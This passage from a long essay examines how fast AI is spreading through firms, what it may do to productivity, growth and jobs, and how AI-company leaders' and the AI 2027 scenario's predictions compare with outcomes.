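| Working hours in which people used it | 0.5–3.5% | August 2024 |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 10% | September 2025 |
| People using generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| The same firms, weighted by their number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
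| Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks | 23% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Firms using AI in more than three business functions | About 8% | November 2025 to January 2026 |

Both the 41% and the 8% in this table are accurate for the end of 2025, so the table can support either an enthusiastic or a sceptical account. Much of the difference comes from firm size. Most American firms are small, and small firms use AI less, so the figure nearly doubles when firms are weighted by number of staff. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% were already using AI. In August 2026, *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* still showed roughly a fifth of the smallest firms using AI, compared with more than a third of the largest.

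Employees and employers can also adopt AI separately. Some people use a chatbot at work even though their firm has no formal plan for AI, and some firms use AI in a business function without any of their staff using it in their own tasks.

Workers who use AI may spend little time on it. If two workers in five used it in August 2024 and it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, the average user spent between half an hour and three and a half hours on it in a 40-hour week. That was before coding agents became common, so the hours are probably higher now, especially for programmers.

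Use within firms was also limited. Among firms with AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Among firms whose workers used AI in their tasks, 65% reported three or fewer kinds of task, most commonly writing, analysing documents and searching for information.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. They also discuss an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but that count included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

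Some of the highest figures are hard to interpret. *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (Gordon, 2026) puts the share of companies using AI at almost 90%. This is so far above the Census Bureau's figure that it must rest on a much looser definition of use or a sample of much larger companies.

Comparisons with older technologies can also overstate how quickly people have taken up generative AI. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But PCs were expensive and chatbots are free to try, and neither figure accounts for how long people spent using the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC after accounting for hours of use. They also object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT gaining 100 million users in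 two months. A year later it apparently had 200 million, so growth had already slowed.

Firms' plans suggest that AI adoption will grow steadily rather than suddenly. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9% did. More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, but actual use had not passed 20% by early May. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the share of firms using AI, but revenue also rises when existing users use AI more.

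None of these surveys measures how much AI matters in a person's day. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, calls AI a "rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the whole revolution could take a century. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still listed the pace of diffusion among the subjects that need better evidence.

### Why AI might spread faster than electricity did

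The 40 years that factories took to adopt electricity may be a poor guide to AI. An owner who wanted the full benefit of electricity had to get a power supply, buy dozens of motors and often put up a new building. Anyone with a working steam plant had good reason to wait until it wore out. A firm that wants to use AI already has computers and an internet connection, and it can start with a subscription. When a laboratory improves its model, existing customers may get the new version the same day.

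Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has removed a delay that gave people time to learn to use the internet. In the 1990s, people often waited years for computers to get cheaper, and meanwhile they practised at work or at a friend's house. With AI, people have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes diffusion slightly faster but makes it feel dramatically faster.

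Unlike an electric motor, AI can also help with its own installation. It can read a firm's manuals, write the software that links it to an old database and answer staff questions about how to use it. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies required firms to change the jobs. If so, firms adopting AI might avoid what was the most expensive part of electrification.

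The more radical objection is that AI may enter firms as a worker rather than a tool. A newly hired accountant gets a desk and a password, asks colleagues how things work and is useful within weeks, without the company having to rebuild its accounts department. An AI that could do the same would spread as fast as firms can hire, so electrification would be the wrong comparison.

Hiring also takes time. Suppose a fifth of a firm's employees leave each year, and the firm gives every vacated job to an AI but dismisses nobody. AI would hold 67% of the jobs after five years (1 − 0.8⁵), and the move from 10% to 90% would take almost ten years, about as long as on the logistic curve with k = 0.44. The AI-as-worker argument therefore shortens the timescale from several decades to about one without assuming any layoffs. For a faster change, firms would have to dismiss people or lose customers to new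 firms that had used AI from the start, and a transformation within two or three years would require this on a large scale.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor reply

One objection is that "deployment is not diffusion". A model can reach every customer overnight, but customers still have to work out which tasks to give it and how to avoid its mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply to the worker argument. A new employee picks up a firm's unwritten rules, such as which manager has to see a contract first. AI models learn mainly from records, which many firms don't want to share with an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect that AI will have to learn separately in each sector, and perhaps in each organisation for complex work. They also expect AI's unreliability to keep people in charge, so that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking its work.

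Even a good AI worker may speed up the wrong part of the job. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI helps with steps that earlier software had already made quick, but not with the real bottlenecks. They mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the harm from not modernising it is obvious.

In 2025, OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and even to individual farmers, to fit its models to their work. This supports the objection that AI takes human work to install. OpenAI had some of the best AI in the world, and it probably would not have sent engineers if that AI could have installed itself.

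Scott Alexander, who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" for the AI Futures Project, thinks the two sides disagree mainly about recursive self-improvement, and was surprised that the essay hardly mentions it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system. In a footnote, though, they grant that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

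They concede more in the footnote than their main text allows. They write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their argument, because it never depended on capabilities. But two of the barriers they describe, unreliability and the difficulty of learning unwritten rules, are shortcomings of present AI. A system that learned a firm's habits as quickly as a good recruit, and made no more mistakes, would remove both, though the monthly committee meeting and the need for a licensed signature would remain. So k depends partly on what AI can do, and a forecaster who expects much better AI by 2028 can consistently expect faster adoption too, but still with some delay.

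### Software development as a test

AI was first used heavily in software development, so both arguments can be tested there. Conditions for adoption are close to ideal because programmers already do all their work on computers, can check the results quickly, rarely need a licence, and can build whatever tools they lack.

The leading laboratories adopted AI much faster than electrification took place. In early 2025 AI was still slowing down the programmers in METR's experiment, and in April Narayanan and Kapoor described its effect on real-world software engineering as hard to measure but apparently modest. A little over a year later, Anthropic's staff were merging code at eight times their old rate, and by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's code. The programmers in METR's experiment worked elsewhere, so this isn't a direct before-and-after comparison, but a change this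 large within 18 months is hard to reconcile with a speed limit of decades. If the share of code that AI writes goes from 10% to 90% in two years, the logistic growth rate k is 2.2 per year, twenty times the value for a 40-year transition.

Software development also supports the worker argument. A coding agent can take a task from a list, change the program and submit the change for review, much as a colleague would. The laboratories didn't have to reorganise software development before agents became useful, because programmers already handed work to each other and checked it.

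Most code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, which is the part of the job Narayanan and Kapoor said people would keep. Kwa estimates that Anthropic's researchers have also gained much less than you would expect from the rise in code. Early electrified factories had the same problem. They transformed one input, but the rest of the process still ran at its old pace.

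Specifying a task for AI agents can be a large part of the work, as a demonstration in May 2026 shows. Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, that student operating systems are easy to find online, and that Google had released neither the code nor the agents' logs. They still counted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. But a prompt that long is a detailed specification, and few firms have anything like it written down for their own work.

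Outside the laboratories, only about 7% of American firms used AI in information technology last winter, or 41% of the firms that had AI, according to the Census Bureau's working paper. The 7% figure understates how far AI has spread among professional programmers, because many small businesses have no IT department and the figure predates most of 2026's coding agents. Still, a regional insurer can buy nearly the same coding agent as a leading technology company on the same day, so access wouldn't explain why one reorganised its programming around the agent while the other used it to tidy up spreadsheets.

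Software is therefore evidence against a single speed limit for the whole economy. It also shows why fast early growth can mislead. If a tenth of firms were like the laboratories, with 10% of them using AI today and k = 2.2, while the rest started at 2% with k = 0.11, the overall share would rise from about 3% to 11% in two years. Anyone who extended that trend would expect AI to keep spreading quickly, but the share would reach only 13% after another two years.

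A forecast that extends the laboratories' pace of adoption to other work depends on workers being able to check AI's output about as easily as a programmer runs a test, and on employers letting them rearrange their own jobs. Nursing meets neither condition, while bookkeeping comes fairly close to meeting the first because the accounts have to balance.

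## From wide use to economic change

Wide use of AI transforms an economy only if it covers a large part of all work, makes that work much cheaper, and the remaining work doesn't become a bottleneck. If every firm in a country handed its bookkeeping to AI next year, adoption for that task would be complete. But if bookkeeping made up 1% of the country's costs and AI halved them, the country could produce the same goods for only 0.5% less, and few people would notice any change in the economy.

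### Tasks affected times cost saved

Economists usually express the gain as a rise in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. As long as the changes are small,

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks done with AI × cost saved on those tasks

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula, which weights each task by what the economy spends on it, to produce what became the best-known low forecast. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs. Acemoglu took 20% of tasks, by value, to be exposed to AI and expected firms to find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each automated task. Labour is 53.5% of the total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity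 gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year.

In the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher numbers into the same formula and got 6.8%. None of their inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply to a factor of ten.

Both forecasts are older than today's coding agents. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use newer inputs, in a working paper that Anthropic's research institute published in September. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, but that people use it for only about 10% of the instances of those tasks. (If the task is reviewing contracts, an instance is one contract.) AI therefore does or helps with 1.4% of all work, well below Acemoglu's 4.6%. They are more optimistic about savings. Field trials and leading firms suggest that AI cuts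 the labour cost of an instance by 26% to 36%, which is 0.30 to 0.45 in the logarithms their formula uses. With labour at 60% of income, the gain so far is

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45) = 0.25% to 0.38%

That is already about half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. The share of tasks is the less certain input. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that 5.7% of work tasks were AI-assisted at the end of 2025, about four times the share that Korinek and colleagues use. With the same savings, Todd's figure would mean a gain of 1% to 1.5%. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since a task can count as "assisted" even when AI did very little of it, while the lower figure gives assistance half weight.

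The table shows how much the answer changes with each input. The first column of results uses Acemoglu's saving, the second a middle value for mid-2026, and the third the most optimistic assumption for 2030 in the Anthropic paper.

| Share of all work done with AI | Saving of 14.4% | Saving of 21% | Saving of 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (mid-2026 estimate) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 4.6% (Acemoglu's ten-year forecast) | 0.7% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
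| 12% ("substantial" scenario for 2030) | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| 30% ("extreme" scenario for 2030) | 4.3% | 6.3% | 14.4% |

Total output can rise by more than productivity, because automation shifts work from people to machines and firms then build more machines. Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios, without assigning probabilities to them. In the "substantial" scenario, productivity is about 3% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, and GDP is 8.3% higher. In the "extreme" scenario, GDP is 32% higher and growing by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The "modest" scenario adds only 1.6% to GDP.

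### Growth limited by slow work

The simple formula works for small changes because it assumes that spending stays in roughly the same proportions. If AI makes some work almost free, those proportions will change. Imagine an economy with two equally weighted inputs: A is work that AI can improve, such as software and paperwork, and B is work it can't yet do, such as nursing and roofing. If one substitutes poorly for the other, output is

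Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

At the start, A, B and output Y all equal 1. If A rises tenfold while B stays at 1, output rises to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8, and further increases in A can't take it past 2.

| A | Output | Share of spending that goes to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| No limit | Approaches 2 | Approaches 0% |

The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, but the last column also involves prices. As A becomes plentiful, its price falls faster than purchases of it rise. A hospital that gets its paperwork for a tenth of the price doesn't want ten times as much paperwork, so it spends the savings on nurses, and nursing becomes a larger part of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to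 AI, which they treat as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation.

History offers some support. *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026) is a Chinese translation of a recent journal article by Charles Jones, who worked on both the Anthropic paper and the earlier one with Aghion. Jones points out that American output per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years, even though electricity, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time. Each made some work far cheaper but left other work as a "weak link". Jones thinks growth could pass 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, but he expects this to take decades. He finished the article before joining Anthropic as a paid employee in June.

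The ceiling on output in the example depends on how easily people can substitute one kind of work for another, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. The example uses an elasticity of 0.5, so when the price of A falls by 10% relative to B, people use only about 5% more of A relative to B. An elasticity of 0.25 would lower the ceiling from 2 to 1.26, and one of 0.75 would raise it to 8. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. Korinek and colleagues also use 0.5, but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. They add that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, assume a value lower than 0.5.

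The example also assumes that workers stay where they are. If AI makes the people in A ten times as productive, many of them could move to B. With the best division of workers between the two, output reaches 2.3 instead of 1.8. The ceiling rises from 2 to 4, because as productivity in A keeps growing, eventually everybody works in B. But an accountant can't become a nurse in a month. In American data from 2010 to 2019, only 19% of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found a job moved to another kind of work.

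Output can grow very fast for a few years even if it has a ceiling. If A doubles every year in the two-input economy, output grows by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second, 11% in the third and only 3% in the fifth. The "extreme" scenario reaches 15% growth in a similar way, with an elasticity of 0.5 and no robots. Slow sectors are therefore a strong objection to predictions of lasting explosive growth, but a weaker one to predictions of a few years of very fast growth.

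### Growth when machines can do everything

In the opposing model, B disappears. AI does all the mental work, robots do all the physical work, and both build more machines. Normally each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many people to run them. Machines that need no people don't have this problem, so output grows in proportion to the stock of machines:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation

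Full automation alone isn't enough to cause explosive economic growth. In the Anthropic paper, the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output and loses 5% of its value a year. If a quarter of output goes into new capital, growth is 0.25/3.5 − 0.05, or about 2%. Growth would be much faster if machines became much more productive for their price. If a machine could produce output worth its price in one year, growth would be 20%, or 5% if machines wore out at 20% a year, as chips that last five years would. If AI research also kept improving the machines, growth would keep accelerating.

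The two models differ on whether there will still be necessary work that only people can do or that customers want people to do. Proponents of explosive growth can accept the 150-year record and still expect the pattern to break, because earlier machines replaced muscles or a few narrow mental skills. That made human intelligence more valuable, but AI could replace the intelligence too. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the huge range of growth forecasts to three questions: whether the unevenness of AI's abilities is temporary, how much institutions slow AI down, and whether AI can automate innovation.

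#### The argument over double-digit growth

Several people in the AI industry have predicted economic growth far faster than any rich country has had. Dario Amodei has suggested 10% to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, published in September, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) respond that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. Their baseline is 4% to 5%.

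Moll and Imas recommend first asking how rich people will be, then working out the growth rate that requires. Income that doubles in 15 years needs growth of 4.7% a year, more than twice the present rate. At 16.6%, people would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. The exercise is helpful, but it can also make a forecast seem more extreme than it is. Moll and Imas take a remark by Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, about "economic doublings" in the 2030s to mean 100% growth a year, but two doublings in that decade would need only about 15% a year.

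Moll and Imas agree that nothing in standard theory forbids explosive growth, and they can produce it with a model from an undergraduate course. They argue that it requires five things at once:

- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
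- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second condition applies the slow-sector argument to what customers buy. If people get cheap software and spend the savings on restaurants, private tutors and beachfront houses, growth depends on how fast the supply of those can expand. The fifth condition looks stricter than necessary, because in the "extreme" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15% in 2030 even though faster research has by then raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6%.

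That 0.6% is not good evidence against the roadmaps either. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model can't produce the runaway growth the roadmaps describe, and they call their result a likely lower bound.

Moll and Imas have bet that American economic growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They could win the bet and still be badly wrong about the baseline, because growth of 12% in even one year would be extraordinary.

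#### Quiggin's knife-edge

In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) explains that he read the discussion and realised he had covered the main point two decades earlier. His *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), about a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, argued that cheaper computing has two possible effects. Computers may do much the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case they gradually stop contributing to growth. Or they may take over more and more of the economy, which then grows at the pace of computing. Communications had gone the second way, with progress jumping from 4% or 5% a year to 70% once the signals were digital.

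The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning how much more of it people buy when it gets cheaper. If the price halves, total spending falls by 29% with an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by 41% with an elasticity of 1.5. After ten halvings, spending has either shrunk to a thirty-second of its old level or grown 32-fold. The economy therefore stays on its familiar path only if the elasticity is close to one, a condition Quiggin calls a knife-edge. The elasticity can't stay above one forever, since spending on computing can't exceed all spending, but it could stay there long enough to change the economy.

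Quiggin (2026) applied the argument to AI on 29 November in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. Quiggin argues that if superintelligent agents arrive, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform coding and mathematics but leave most other fields much as they are, and investors will lose most of the money they put into data centres. Quiggin finds the second outcome a bit more plausible at present, citing a chart that shows spending on AI flattening, but says nobody can be sure.

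Revenue from earlier in the year supports the other outcome. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July, more than expert forecasters had predicted for December. Such fast sales growth while AI gets cheaper suggests an elasticity above one. However, some of the growth comes from customers who have only just discovered the product and would have bought it even at a constant price.

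### Output from building data centres and from using AI

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. The data-centre boom is therefore poor evidence that AI makes firms more productive, though forecasters often cite it as a sign of AI's economic importance.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American AI projects will need about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would be larger than the building of the railways or the electricity system.

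Its effect on American output has been much smaller. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimated it with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and the equipment in them exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, mostly computers and communications equipment, which add nothing to American GDP. The rest raised GDP by about 0.3%. Rising share prices also made people richer, so they spent more, which brought the total increase to about 0.6%.

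Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to produce small responses, partly because its estimates come from calmer times. But this result depends mostly on the import share, and Furman thinks the true share may be even higher. If the data-centre boom and the gains in AI share prices both disappeared, growth in the model would be roughly half a percentage point lower the following year. Henriques (2026), in *The AI payoff is real. The timeline is the problem*, reports that Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, expects the boom's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027.

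None of these figures includes gains from using AI. Furman believes such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". That may be because the gains are too small to pick out in productivity figures, which often move by a percentage point for other reasons. The task-based estimate of 0.25% to 0.38% since 2024 comes to no more than 0.15% a year.

Company accounts show little more evidence of a general gain from AI. Henriques reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found profit margins and revenue per worker rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500. Both measures are weak tests, because they can stay flat if competition leads firms to pass savings from AI on to customers through lower prices. Still, a large and general gain should have shown up somewhere in these accounts.

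GDP will also miss some benefits altogether. Someone who gets free help with a tax form or a sick child from a chatbot is better off, but the national accounts don't record that benefit.

### Effects on employment

Employment figures have caused more alarm than output figures, but national totals are hard to interpret. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) noted in February that American job creation and labour force growth had both been near zero over the previous year. When few people are joining the labour force, job growth can be slow even if AI has replaced no one.

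Researchers can use payroll and government records to follow individual workers and compare those with more and less exposure to AI. The two best-known studies of this kind date from 2025 and seem to disagree. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, combined surveys of Danish workers with government records. It found no significant effect on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

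Both results may be right. If firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, an average over all existing workers will hardly change. But neither study covers the agents that firms bought in 2026. In September, Korinek and colleagues still described the effects on the labour market as relatively muted.

Even clear job losses wouldn't prove that rapid economic growth is about to begin. Suppose AI takes over tasks that make up 10% of all costs in the economy, but does them only 5% more cheaply than people did. Productivity would rise by just 0.5%. Economists call this "so-so automation". It can put many people out of work while making the country only slightly richer, so evidence on jobs and evidence on growth need to be assessed separately.

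### The productivity J-curve

Weak productivity figures don't prove much either, because a firm's early spending on AI can hide its early gains. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in 2021 and called it a J-curve because measured productivity dips before it rises. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has used it to discuss AI.

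Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year. For one year, it moves five workers off production to tidy its records and redesign jobs around AI. Output falls to 95 units, and measured productivity falls by 5%, because statisticians count the five workers' hours but not the improvements they make to the organisation. After the reorganisation, the 100 workers make 110 units a year. Measured productivity rises by 16% from its low point, although the true gain since the start is 10%.

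If AI had also helped the remaining 95 workers to make 5% more during the first year, output would have been 99.75 units, almost unchanged. Flat productivity is therefore consistent both with AI having no effect and with large early gains being offset by the work of a large reorganisation. Factories went through a long period of such offsetting when they electrified.

The J-curve is weaker support for optimistic timelines than optimists sometimes suggest. Firms have the same bad first year whether their reorganisation succeeds or fails, so an early dip doesn't show that a rise will follow. Optimists who explain flat figures as hidden investment also need to give a date by which that investment should produce gains, because otherwise no result could count against their theory.

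In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a Stanford expert's view that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the country was entering the curve's "harvest phase". Nine months later, Furman could still barely see an effect. If productivity growth did double, the direct savings in the task-based estimate explain only a small part of it. The rest would have to come from earlier reorganisation that is now raising productivity, or from something other than AI.

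Better statistics wouldn't settle the argument yet, because the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues start from the same figures for mid-2026 and differ at first by no more than a few tenths of a percent of GDP. Almost all the difference between 1.6% and 32% by 2030 appears after 2027.

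## Announced dates compared with what happened

Critics of AI companies often say that their leaders announce dates and then miss them, and enough of those dates have now passed to check. On what AI can do, the leaders have mostly named dates that were months too early, while many experts who expected slower progress named dates that were years too late. The leaders have been less accurate about how much AI would change companies and jobs.

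### Six statements by company leaders

The verdicts in this table hold each statement to its own wording and deadline.

| Statement | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024: AI will be smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025: the first agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | First half too vague, second half missed |
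| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025: AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Late at Anthropic, missed in the industry |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Met at Anthropic |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 2026 to 2030 | Too vague to score |
| Altman, October 2025: an "intern-level" research assistant | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own judgement |

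Musk's prediction was far off. In late 2025, the best AI agent did as well as a professional on only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website's record of prominent predictions, marks both Musk's statement and Altman's about the workforce as missed. That is fair for the half of Altman's statement about companies' output. Even in October 2026, Apollo's chief economist saw no sign that AI was raising productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). But agents did start work in 2025, at least as programmers. By September of that year, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Altman's "may" and "first" also made this half of the statement very hard to get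 wrong, since one agent at one firm would have been enough.

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Payroll records show that employment of young workers has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, but by far less than half. The five years end in May 2030. If the losses haven't happened by then, the statement still won't strictly be wrong, because Amodei said only that they could happen.

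OpenAI set the target for an AI research intern and also judged whether it had met that target. Its claim of success is believable because its definition only requires the intern to handle well-defined tasks. Anyone who expects an intern to handle poorly defined tasks as well would say OpenAI is late.

### Whose code, and how much of it

Amodei's prediction about code is the most disputed of the six, partly because he didn't say whose code he meant. Most people took him to mean everyone's, and on that reading he was wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded after six months that the industry had not reached the predicted 90%, though it noted that the share would be hard to measure. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, which gave the prediction an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20%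 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the share was clearly far below 90%.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* took the more charitable reading, that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. In October 2025, seven months after the prediction, Amodei said that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer, Marc Benioff, asked whether AI wrote 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said that it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared programs, and 90% on only a minority of teams. Counting scripts that people run once and throw away would bring the share closer to 90%. Also in October 2025, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Claude Code wrote "most code" but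 would not give a percentage (Michigan Public, 2025).

By January 2026, Cherny had written that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code and that he had not edited a line by hand for more than two months (Fortune (2026)). There is reason for caution, because Cherny runs Claude Code and Redwood Research had already found an employee's earlier claim of 90% to be false. But the figure fits the later rise in the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged. If it is roughly right, AI's share of Anthropic's code passed 90% seven to ten months after Amodei predicted it would take three to six.

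The bolder half of the prediction proved more accurate. Amodei had said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code, and at Anthropic that happened in ten months. Many readers never saw the "may", which was missing from a photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) that said AI would be writing all code a year later.

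None of this shows how much faster Anthropic's engineers worked. Redwood Research guessed that even with AI writing 90% of the code, the engineers would be less than twice as productive.

In October 2026, Todd compared many forecasts with what had happened and offered a rule of thumb. When company leaders predicted something within six months, a reader would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months. Amodei's 90% prediction fits this rule, which implies multiplying the predicted wait by one to three. Altman announced OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher 29 months ahead, so the rule gives a range from March 2028 to January 2033. That range is too wide to help either side much, and it is unknown whether a rule based on short-range predictions works for longer ones.

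### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027* contains more checkable numbers than any company's plan, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, have graded its predictions. They scored each quantity by its pace of change, where 1 means it changed as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026, and a July note revised this to about 75%. The table shows three of the results, along with a later revenue figure from Todd.

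| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The coding result was the worst of these. The best score rose only 2.5 points from its starting level of 72%, instead of the 13 points the scenario predicted. Revenue, by contrast, went from slightly ahead of the scenario to 70% above it. This counts against the view that the scenario exaggerated everything, since revenue depends on what customers will pay for.

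The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and got 58% to 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but they thought these figures were a worse guide.

The team's forecast of METR's time horizons can count as a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. In 2025 the horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the team's published graph, which contained an error. The first comparison is the better test of the model, but readers in April 2025 saw the published curve.

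Research uplift, the speedup in AI research from using AI, drives the whole scenario, but it progressed at just 17% of the predicted pace. Most of the shortfall came from a lower starting point, and uplift grew from there at about the speed the authors had expected. They now believe that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they thought when they wrote the scenario, so their estimate for the end of the year only reached the level they had originally assumed for the beginning.

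The scenario's non-numerical predictions also have a mixed record. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues thought the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. In the next chapter, China merges its AI projects and concentrates its computing power, but they found no sign of that. They also judged that the leading American companies had not yet reached the security level the scenario gives them. Their largest numerical error was about public concern, which had not risen in the survey they chose. They wondered whether they should have used a different measure, since people clearly talk about AI more than before.

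The August grading put the pace at 70–90%. New data explain some of the improvement, but the team had also stopped counting its oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the poor result on SWE-bench. There are decent reasons to drop a forecast once its date is long past, but leaving out old failures tends to raise the grade over time.

The scenario runs for 32 months, from publication in April 2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would take 49 months and end in May 2029. At 75%, it would take 43 months and end in November 2028. Both dates assume that the scenario, which has been roughly right about its quiet early part, will be equally right about the intelligence explosion at the end, which can't be graded yet.

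### Later, then earlier again

The authors moved their forecasts later while events were lagging behind their scenario, then moved them earlier again in 2026. The first three rows of the table give medians for top-expert-dominating AI, the team's definition of AGI.

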